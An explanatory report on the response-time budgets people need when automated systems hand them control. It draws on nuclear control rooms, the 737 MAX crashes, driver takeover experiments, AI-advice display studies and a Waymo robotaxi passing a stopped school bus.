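How much this could help depends on how much of the variation in response times the signals explain. Without them, the time budget in the 10-minute example has to be about 23 minutes to cover 95% of crews. If the signals explained half the variance in the logarithm of the response times, an operator in a typical state would need only 18 minutes, and one whose readings indicated moderate slowness would need about 25. If they explained a tenth of the variance, the typical operator's budget would fall by only one minute.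 A weak predictor is hardly worth an eye tracker used only to set the time budget.

The signals are also ambiguous. Pupils widen in dim light as well as under mental effort, and heart rate changes with movement and alarm. An eye tracker can show that an operator hasn't yet looked at the relevant display, and so can't have understood the information on it, but it can't show whether an operator who has looked has understood. These measures are better suited to estimating workload, meaning how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up, but a high workload doesn't always slow an operator down.

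Few trained operators are available to take part in research. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes a project in which the NRC and the University of Central Florida use students instead and measure their performance and physiological workload on common control-room tasks. Using students allows larger samples, but a link between heart rate and response time in students may not hold for an operator with 20 years' practice. Researchers have applied the same idea to drivers who have to take back control of a car, and volunteers for those studies are much easier to find.

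### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data it needs | Validation | Slow responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-network simulation | Durations for each step and the chance of each wrong turn | Strong for routine work, weaker for emergencies | Missing unless the analyst includes wrong turns and people who are slow throughout |
| Simulator timing | Many crews performing the same scenario | Direct for typical crews, but extrapolated for rare failures | Observed, but in very small numbers |
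| Live signals | Signals and response times from similar people doing the same task | Better established for workload than for response time | Identifiable in advance if the signals predict well |

Before a system exists, simulation is often the only practical way to estimate task time, and it is good at showing which step takes the longest or which design is slower. Once a realistic simulator is available, timing crews on it gives better evidence for a time budget, because crews will make mistakes that the analyst did not expect. Live signals may justify giving a particular operator more time. Using them to give an operator less time is riskier, because the operator would have no spare time if the prediction were wrong.

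All of these methods can give a wrong estimate if the test leaves out something that makes the real task hard, as happened in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. The software acted when either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after they released the switches.

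The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made, based on FAA guidance, when it assessed what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure, and that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and that they would follow the emergency steps they had memorized, which for a runaway stabilizer included switching off its electric motor.

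The NTSB report doesn't give a figure in seconds for this response. A US House committee that investigated the aircraft reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed about four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The pilots felt the controls grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. A faulty sensor would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Based on its assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

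On 29 October 2018, the captain's stick shaker activated as Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew countered it with the switches on the control wheel. MCAS later pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

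A different crew had dealt with the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several movements before they noticed the pattern and switched off the stabilizer's motor. The captain switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced a similar fault after leaving Addis Ababa. MCAS's first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it with the trim switches about three seconds after it ended. After a second movement, the crew discussed the cutoff switches and used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the motor was on again.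 MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

All three crews used the switches to counter the first movement, the kind of response a reaction-time test measures. Recognizing a runaway stabilizer amid warnings about a stall, airspeed and altitude took longer and happened differently each time. Boeing's estimate treated the quick response and the diagnosis as one step. A task-network model with a step for deciding which warning to deal with first might have exposed the problem. Timing ordinary crews during a simulated sensor failure would have tested the estimate directly.

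The estimate also depends on who is tested. HeraldNet's coverage of the NTSB recommendations includes a suggestion that tests should involve regular airline pilots, not only highly experienced test pilots. In terms of the worked example, a sample of only test pilots may give a median that is too low and a spread that is too narrow, and both make failure look rarer than it is.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. It made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing and other airliner makers reassess any system for which they had assumed an immediate and correct response, taking into account every alert the pilots might face. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and write those methods into its rules.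 The NTSB also wanted the agency to set standards for displays that show pilots which action to take first, and then to require those displays on airliners.

FAA rules already required alerts to be easy to understand when several occurred together. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which also directed the FAA to require safety assessments of significant design changes to airliners, and to have those assessments consider realistic pilot response times. The Act does not set a response time in seconds, so the manufacturer still has to estimate one and the FAA has to judge whether the estimate is realistic.

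## How long do drivers need to take back control?

Researchers have probably timed drivers more often than any other operators of automated machines. Most of this work concerns conditional automation (Level 3), in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. The driver doesn't have to watch the road and may read or play a game, but must take over when the car signals.

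### The takeover sequence

A takeover begins when the car approaches something it can't handle, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a crash. The car sounds an alarm and displays a message. The driver puts down any phone or tablet, looks at the road, reaches for the wheel and pedals, works out what is wrong and starts to steer or brake.

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate if the wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10% of its travel, because smaller movements may only steady the car. The driver then needs more time to complete the manoeuvre before the car reaches the obstacle. The time budget therefore has two parts:

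time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

In most experiments, the time budget is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle at its current speed. To give the driver seven seconds at 120 km/h, the car must detect the obstacle from 233 metres away, so the range of its sensors limits the time budget.

### How long the first input takes

An analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite this analysis in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles on takeovers.

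Traffic explains some of this variation. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than half a second. Older drivers were about as fast as younger ones in that experiment. In another, where everyone was reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61.

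Takeover times also have a long upper tail, like the response times of nuclear crews. The same young drivers averaged 3.32 seconds in medium traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. If their times followed the lognormal curve that engineers use for control-room crews, half would act within about three seconds, but 12% would take more than five seconds and 2% more than seven.

Records from real roads show much shorter times. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and the average time for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from these data. However, the records come from companies testing automated cars in California. Their trained test drivers were already watching the road for moments when they had to step in, whereas a Level 3 driver may be reading.

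Such records can also include many routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adopts a narrower reporting measure, and one argument for it was that it would exclude these. The 1.14-second figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary, distracted driver would respond. It also doesn't show that people react faster in real cars than in simulators, because the drivers and their instructions differed too.

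### What drivers did with two extra seconds

One of the most influential experiments, reported in *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), compared time budgets of five and seven seconds. The drivers were 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator of an automated car travelling at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless the alarm sounded. Each driver did a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console.

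After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the right lane, and the alarm sounded at the same moment. Half the drivers had five seconds before impact and half had seven. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which the researchers had left empty. A separate group drove the same route by hand without an alarm.

| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
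|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Hardest acceleration or braking after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Hardest acceleration or braking when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with the longer budget waited longer before acting. On average, the first input of any kind came after 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one, so drivers used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before their first input and had 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

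Takeover time therefore depends partly on how much time drivers are given. If volunteers given five seconds act after two, a designer can't conclude that two seconds is enough, because the volunteers were hurrying. In terms of the drift-diffusion model, drivers in the five-second group may have acted on less evidence. Three of them stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily.

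Even with seven seconds, the distracted drivers performed worse than manual drivers. Their manoeuvres were about twice as harsh as those of manual drivers who had only five seconds. Only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so some successful takeovers could have ended in a collision if there had been a car in the blind spot.

The groups were small. Gold and colleagues analysed 15 drivers with the shorter time budget and 13 with the longer, after excluding four who had noticed the crash too early, and the manual groups had only five and eight. The difference in acceleration was statistically significant between automated and manual driving, but not between the two automated groups. The participants were also young, with an average age of 28.

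### Acting before understanding

A driver can start steering before knowing how fast the car is going or what is behind it. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath measured this delay in a simulator with 60 people aged 20 to 76. One group drove by hand, a second watched the automated car drive, a third read articles on a tablet, and a fourth played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to stop playing.

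| What the Tetris players did | Time by which 90% had done it |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3 to 4 s |
| Had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7 to 8 s |
| Looked in a mirror and at the speedometer | 12 to 15 s |

Some drivers were therefore in control of a car at motorway speed for several seconds before checking their speed or the traffic behind them. By most measures of takeover time, they had already finished taking over. By contrast, 90% of the drivers who had been watching the road had their hands on the wheel after about 2.5 seconds, which is another reason to be careful with records from test drivers.

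The glances measure understanding imperfectly, since a driver may realize that the lane ahead is closed without looking at the speedometer. The people driving by hand also took several seconds to make these glances, and the distracted drivers were at most about five seconds slower, so much of the 12 to 15 seconds would have passed even without automation.

The delay did not clearly make the drivers less safe. Collisions and critical situations were about as common after a takeover as in manual driving, and drivers who had just taken over braked as promptly for a critical event as those who had been driving all along. The heavily distracted drivers drove somewhat more slowly after taking over, which Kuehn and colleagues interpret as caution.

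These drivers had more time than Gold's because the simulated car could keep its lane, slow down and stop before an obstacle while it waited. Some drivers did not take over within ten seconds, and the car then stopped by itself. Kuehn and colleagues concluded that a takeover period must be longer than eight seconds if at least 90% of drivers are to react correctly. Their figures for mirror and speedometer checks suggest that eight seconds is enough to regain the controls but often too short for a considered decision.

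### Why the buffer is longer than the takeover

Braking distance determines part of the buffer. A car braking steadily at a rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in *v*/2*a* seconds, so the driver needs at least that much buffer to stop in time.

An emergency stop from 120 km/h at 8 m/s² needs a buffer of 2.1 seconds, while a firm but ordinary stop at 3 m/s² needs 5.6 seconds. The drivers in Gold's five-second group had about 2.9 seconds left after their first input, so those who chose to stop had to brake at an average of at least 5.7 m/s². Drivers who change lanes instead need time to check the mirror and blind spot, and perhaps to wait for a gap.

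The time budgets that researchers recommend are consistent with this calculation. Liang and colleagues took ten studies that recommended a budget and subtracted the takeover time in each to find the buffer left over. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Without one study that recommended a 15-second budget, the average buffer is 5.3 seconds.

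These recommendations are stronger evidence that short budgets are dangerous than that any particular budget is long enough. The review lists 11 studies of fixed budgets, including one that reported no takeover times. In eight of them, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, and two of those eight had tested only one budget. If a study finds that seven seconds is better than four, ten seconds might still be better than seven.

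The researchers also used different criteria. Wan and Wu looked for a takeover that was both safe and efficient. They tested time budgets from three to 60 seconds and judged ten seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan asked older drivers how they felt, and the drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable time also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

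### Can a driver have too much time?

In their review, Liang and colleagues hypothesize that takeovers improve as the time budget grows and then get worse, so that a graph of the result looks like an upside-down U. A driver who gets a request long before anything happens may take it for a false alarm and ignore it, or go back to the tablet. They also set out the experiments needed to test the hypothesis.

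There is good evidence that drivers handle the car better with more time, since several experiments besides Gold's found this. There is also reasonable evidence that the benefit levels off. Wan and Wu, for example, found little improvement in safety from very long time budgets.

The evidence for the falling side of the curve is much weaker and mostly concerns drivers' satisfaction and attention, not crashes. Huang and Pitts warned about false alarms, but they compared only four and seven seconds and recommended seven. In another experiment, drivers received an early warning and then a second one telling them to act. They were most satisfied when the two came seven seconds apart, and at nine seconds they paid more attention to their other task. Yin and Pan's results for older drivers suggest the opposite. Even in the review's version of the curve, safety stays high on the falling side while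 comfort and efficiency decline.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), from the same research group, reports a simulator experiment relevant to the peak. Each of 57 people took over nine times from a car travelling at 100 km/h, with a collision blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. Before each request, they did a memory task. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task and the traffic. Drivers whose first input left a buffer of five or six seconds were the most satisfied and felt the least at risk, and they braked more gently than drivers with short buffers. The results for five and six seconds were almost the same.

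The researchers took this as a sign that more time brings little further benefit. But every driver had the same seven-second budget, so the experiment could not show whether longer budgets do harm. The researchers also did not assign the buffers. A driver got a six-second buffer by acting within about one second, and such drivers may have done better because they were more skilled or because the situation was easier. The drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds.

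A time budget that is too short can cause a collision, while the known drawbacks of a longer one are annoyance and wandering attention. If the car can detect the need for a takeover far enough ahead, a longer budget is the safer design, with a further warning near the end for drivers who have returned to their tablets.

### Budgets that adapt to the driver

An adaptive budget gives more time to drivers who are likely to need it. The car predicts the takeover time from the traffic and the driver's state, adds a buffer and issues the request that many seconds before it would reach the obstacle.

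The main argument for adapting the time budget is that a fixed one works better in some conditions than in others. Drivers in the 2025 experiment all had seven seconds, but those in denser traffic braked harder, steered more sharply and felt less safe. After each takeover, drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. Those who had taken longer to act wanted a longer budget, but the buffer they wanted on top of their takeover time changed little.

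Liang and colleagues turned these answers into a rule. If the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, the car adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds, and otherwise it adds 5.30. A driver predicted to need two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need five would get 10.30. The quicker drivers get the larger buffer because the researchers suspect many of them had rushed.

The rule oddly gives drivers less time when their predicted takeover time rises just above three seconds. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one at 3.1 seconds would get only 8.4. A production system would need a smoother formula.

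In a preliminary test, the rule's time budgets were 13% closer to what drivers said they wanted than a fixed budget of seven seconds was. This is weak support for adaptation, because no driver experienced an adaptive budget and the researchers appear to have tested the rule on the same answers they used to design it. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of eight or nine might have done about as well. The test also measured only drivers' preferences, not whether they would have avoided more collisions with an adaptive budget.

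An adaptive budget also depends on how accurately the car predicts the time a driver needs. The 2026 review rates sensors in the steering wheel and pedals as widely validated for this purpose, and eye-tracking cameras and heart-rate monitors as emerging. If the car underestimates the time a driver needs, the difference comes out of the buffer. With a 5.30-second buffer, a driver who takes two seconds longer than predicted has 3.3 seconds left. From 100 km/h, that is enough to stop by braking at about 4.2 m/s², but it leaves little time to look around first.

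The method doesn't help when another car cuts in suddenly, because there is no spare time to allocate. The automated car has to brake or swerve by itself.

### What the law requires

Some countries have a legal minimum for how long a car must wait for the driver to take back control. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads without the driver's input. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h two years later. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

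After requesting a takeover, the car must keep driving safely and turn off any built-in screen the driver was using for something other than driving. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, typically slowing to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds in its Level 3 cars.

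Ten seconds is longer than the seven used in many experiments, and close to what the adaptive rule would give a driver who needs five seconds to act. It would have been enough for 90% of the drivers playing Tetris in Kuehn's study to switch off the automation, but many of them would not yet have checked a mirror and the speedometer.

The legal limit also means something different from the time budgets in most experiments. Gold's drivers would have hit the crash if they had done nothing for seven seconds. Under Regulation 157, the car must avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision until the driver takes over, including by emergency braking. If the driver is still disoriented after ten seconds, the car will usually be slowing down. That makes ten seconds far safer than the same budget in a car that cannot stop itself, although a stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous.

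On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. They cover Level 3 cars and cars that need nobody at the wheel, some of which get help from remote staff. One version of the rules, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 UN agreement. Canada, China and the United States belong to a different agreement, and Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that each must decide whether and how to put the other version, a technical regulation, into national law.

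Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do.

The new rules approach safety differently from rules that set a fixed number of seconds. According to the UN session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars on the road and its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. The law firm Sidley noted that the draft for the second group of countries set no numerical performance requirements.

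Under such rules, a manufacturer could choose an adaptive budget, but it would have to show that the budget is long enough for slow drivers as well as typical ones. Experiments with a few dozen volunteers can't show this on their own. As with the 14 nuclear crews, the sample is too small for a perfect record to prove much. Even if all 57 drivers took back control in time, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

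## What information does the person need?

A driver who takes back control of a car can look through the windscreen, but an operator in a distant control room sees only what the machine sends. Extra time is of little use to that operator if the screen doesn't show the information needed to decide. In the drift-diffusion model, the quality of the evidence matters more than the time allowed, so a better display can help more than more time.

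### What to tell the operator

Decision analysis, a method for making complex, high-stakes choices, breaks a decision into parts. The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) lists three: what the decision maker believes about the situation, expressed as probabilities; the actions available; and how much the decision maker values each possible outcome. Someone answering a machine's request also needs to know what the machine proposes and how long they have to decide. For the naval operator with an unknown vessel on the screen, the full list might look like this.

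| The operator needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| The current state | The vessel is four kilometres from the harbour, approaching at 20 knots, and hasn't answered the radio |
| The machine's proposal and its uncertainty | The software proposes an interception and puts the chance that the vessel is hostile at 20% |
| The alternatives | Let the vessel pass, or follow it at a distance |
| The consequences | An interception leaves another area unwatched for an hour |
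| The deadline | After 90 seconds it will be too late to intercept, and the boats will stay where they are if nobody answers |

An operator who sees only the proposal can accept or refuse it but must think of any alternatives unaided, which makes a considered decision less likely. The operator should also see, with the deadline, what the machine will do when time runs out, because some systems treat silence as approval and others as refusal.

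The machine's uncertainty is most useful as a number, provided the number is accurate. The National Research Council imagines guards who protect a building with software that reliably detects intruders but sometimes mistakes dogs for small vehicles. If the software could accurately report its confidence in each identification, the guards might let it act alone whenever its confidence exceeded a set level.

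### Is it worth the time to look?

More information could always be added to the operator's screen, but reading it takes time. According to the National Research Council, information isn't worth gathering if the decision maker would make the same choice whatever it turned out to be. If it could change the choice, the expected improvement still has to outweigh the time and other resources needed to get it.

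Suppose the operator can only intercept the vessel or let it pass. Intercepting a harmless vessel loses 10 points and letting a hostile one through loses 100. With a 20% chance that the vessel is hostile, intercepting has an expected loss of 8 points (0.8 × 10) and letting it pass has an expected loss of 20 (0.2 × 100). Without further information, the operator should intercept.

A camera image takes 20 seconds to study and gives the right answer 90% of the time, for hostile and harmless vessels alike. If the operator follows it, a hostile vessel gets through in 2% of cases and a boat intercepts a harmless one in 8%. The expected cost falls to 2.8 points, a saving of 5.2. If each second of delay costs 0.1 points, studying the image costs 2 points, so

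net value = saving − cost of time = 5.2 − 2.0 = 3.2

The operator might also read a summary of the vessel's radar track or call the coastguard.

| Source | Correct | Time | Saving | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar summary | 70% | 5 s | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Camera image | 90% | 20 s | 5.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Coastguard | 99% | 60 s | 7.7 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

The radar summary does not help the operator make this decision, although it is right more often than not. Given the harm each mistake would cause, the operator should let the vessel pass only if the chance that it is hostile is below one in 11, or 9.1%. A radar report of "harmless" lowers that chance from 20% to 9.7%, which is still above the threshold, so the operator should intercept whatever the summary shows. A vague label such as "probably harmless" is a poor substitute for a number because it could describe a 5%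 or a 12% chance that the vessel is hostile, and those call for different choices.

The coastguard is the most accurate source but takes too long to be the best one. If the penalty for delay were only 0.02 points per second, calling the coastguard would be the best option. If it were 0.3, the operator should intercept at once without consulting anyone.

Small changes in the other assumptions also matter. If the initial chance of a hostile vessel were 15% instead of 20%, a "harmless" radar report would lower it to 7%, so the operator would let the vessel pass and the summary would be worth reading. The National Research Council recommends varying the figures this way to find out which ones affect the choice. It also acknowledges that people find it hard to assess the probabilities and value the outcomes.

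Operators can't do this arithmetic during a countdown, so designers have to do it beforehand or build it into the display. The National Research Council cites Vista, a 1992 project that used decision theory to choose what to display for time-critical decisions in monitoring Space Shuttle engines.

### Advice before or after the operator's own answer

The order in which information appears also affects the decision. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online volunteers to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%.

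Some volunteers saw the recommendation, with a brief explanation, alongside the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer. In half of the five-minute sessions, a timer counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, though volunteers could keep working after it reached zero. The table gives the averages from the first experiment, which had 159 participants. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a mark. "Bad advice" means a recommendation of an inferior or wrong medicine.

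| Condition | Score | Time per puzzle | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no timer | 58% | 63 s | – |
| No advice, timer | 59% | 41 s | – |
| Advice first, no timer | 74% | 48 s | 51% |
| Advice first, timer | 72% | 39 s | 56% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 75% | 65 s | 37% |
| Own answer first, timer | 75% | 56 s | 42% |

The timer only slightly increased how often people followed bad advice, and the increase among people who saw the advice first could be due to chance. The effect was also hard to isolate because everyone worked both with and without the timer, and people who had worked with it stayed fast after it was removed. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer throughout or without it. This time, the timer significantly increased how often people who saw the advice first followed it when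 it was bad. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were also faster than people who answered first, and the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

The better order depends on how serious a mistake would be. With the timer in the first experiment, people who saw the advice first scored about 1.1 marks a minute, compared with 0.8 for those who answered first. That favours showing the advice immediately when an operator has a long queue of minor cases. For a single decision that nobody can reverse, answering first may be worth the extra 17 seconds because it makes the person less likely to copy the machine's mistake.

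A designer could also show advice only when it is likely to help. Swaroop and colleagues cite Noti and Chen, whose software gave advice only when it was more likely than the person to be right. This improved predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. But withholding advice can make the remaining advice more persuasive. Among people without a timer in the second alien experiment, those who saw advice first on only some puzzles followed bad advice more often than those who saw it on every puzzle.

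### What explanations cost

Designers often add an explanation so that the person can check the machine's reasoning. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, tested such explanations with 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw which facts about the student had most influenced the AI, either highlighted in the data table, plotted in a bar chart or described in text.

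Highlighting made participants take 1.9 times as long over their final answer, the bar chart 3.2 times as long and the text 4.0 times as long. The AI's help raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the AI's own 73%. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong.

The text explanations were persuasive but not very informative. Among people with no previous experience of AI, 77% switched after reading one when the AI was right, and 73% when it was wrong. These figures are uncertain because they come from an exploratory breakdown into small groups, but they suggest that the explanations did little to help those people spot the AI's mistakes.

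In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those shown that explanation missed the instruction. This was the easiest case, and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them. They may have been applying a rough version of the decision-theory test, since explaining what they already believed seemed unlikely to change their choice. But an operator who skips the explanation whenever the machine agrees will miss any sign in it that both of them are wrong.

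People who took longer to answer were not more accurate. Those who gave their final answer within two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds. The slower group probably had harder cases, so this doesn't show that reading the explanations made people less accurate. Nobody in the study was under time pressure, so it shows how long people spend on explanations when they are free to read them. Hurried operators might skip even more.

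*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by a language model's explanations. The explanations changed how often people relied on the AI, but not how accurate their decisions were. People relied on correct predictions more than on incorrect ones, and this difference was clearest when they saw the prediction alone. The most persuasive explanations led to much slower responses, although explanation type accounted for only about 3% of the variation in response time. The recorded times excluded the time the explanations took to appear word by word, so the full delay was longer.

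Explanations may still be useful to trained operators. The participants in Spillner's study had no special expertise in student support, and a list of the facts that influenced a prediction is a limited kind of explanation. A sonar trace or camera image lets an expert check the conclusion against the evidence.

### When to show more and when to show less

The National Research Council attributes many failures of automated systems to machines that don't communicate what they are doing. One of its examples is Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The airport's vertical guidance for instrument landings was out of service, so the pilots had to control the descent by hand. US investigators found that the pilots had unintentionally switched off the automatic control of airspeed. The council lists incomplete awareness of the state of the aircraft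 and its automation as a factor in the crash.

Information about the machine's state easily passes the decision-theory test. A pilot can judge the plane's height above the runway by looking outside, but can't tell that way whether the automation is controlling the speed. A prominent message that the automation has stopped doing so takes a second or two to read and changes what the pilot should do. The same is true of a message about a failed sensor or an action the machine is about to take by itself.

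Extra information does harm when it competes with something more urgent, as the simultaneous warnings did for the 737 MAX crews. Time pressure narrows attention, so each addition to a crowded display makes a hurried operator less likely to look at the right cue. If an explanation quadruples the reading time, a short countdown can also run out before the operator has weighed any alternative.

How much information to show therefore depends on how much time the operator has and how well the designer can foresee the decision. An operator with ten seconds and two familiar options should first see the evidence that best distinguishes between the options. When a control-room crew has half an hour to deal with an unfamiliar fault, the designer can't know which reading will matter, and a display built around the expected faults may hide it. The naval design described earlier is a reasonable compromise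 for cases in between, because the operator can open the unfiltered data when the summary isn't enough.

Some information is also worth showing even if it wouldn't change the present decision. Operators learn from it when the machine is reliable, which they need to know to judge its later proposals. This information can be shown after the deadline, for example in a review at the end of a shift.

### A school bus in Austin

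On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was coming the other way and stopped.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes what happened next. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

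The preliminary report doesn't cover what the assistant saw or how long the answer took. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), assistants can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and see a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives. It is not known which of these tools the assistant used in Austin, or whether a passing car blocked the view. The weather was clear and it was daylight.

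The assistant probably had little situation awareness when the question arrived. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants don't continuously monitor any car and respond only to specific requests. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo put the average time between a request and the answer at "a matter of seconds", including the signal delay, which is usually a fraction of a second. An assistant has to recognize the scene within that time. The NTSB's account doesn't suggest that this answer was urgent, since the robotaxi had already stopped.

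The wording of the question may have contributed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that either condition was false. As the NTSB quotes it, the question also left out that the car might drive on after a "No", the system's confidence level in its own assessment, and how long the assistant could take. The screen may have shown some of this. A clearer request would ask separately about the lights and the stop arms, offer "can't tell" as an answer, and state that the car will wait until the assistant is sure.

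Under the decision-theory test, one answer may also not be enough. Suppose that passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly for it to leave. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. If that chance is 50% before the car asks, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time, a "No" still leaves a 1% chance, which is ten times too high. With these illustrative figures, the car should keep waiting until it has other evidence, such as seeing the stop arms fold away.

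Waymo's letter says that its cars can reject an assistant's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven self-driving vehicle companies, found that all seven gave a similar assurance, and argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on it. The safeguard works best when the car can check the advice itself. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. In Austin, the car asked for a fact, and if it was unsure of that fact, it had less basis for rejecting the answer.

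Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses before, for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes those incidents to a software change. The change caused some cars to determine that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move out of the way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. Better information for remote assistants wouldn't have prevented those incidents, because the fault was in how the software assessed the situation.

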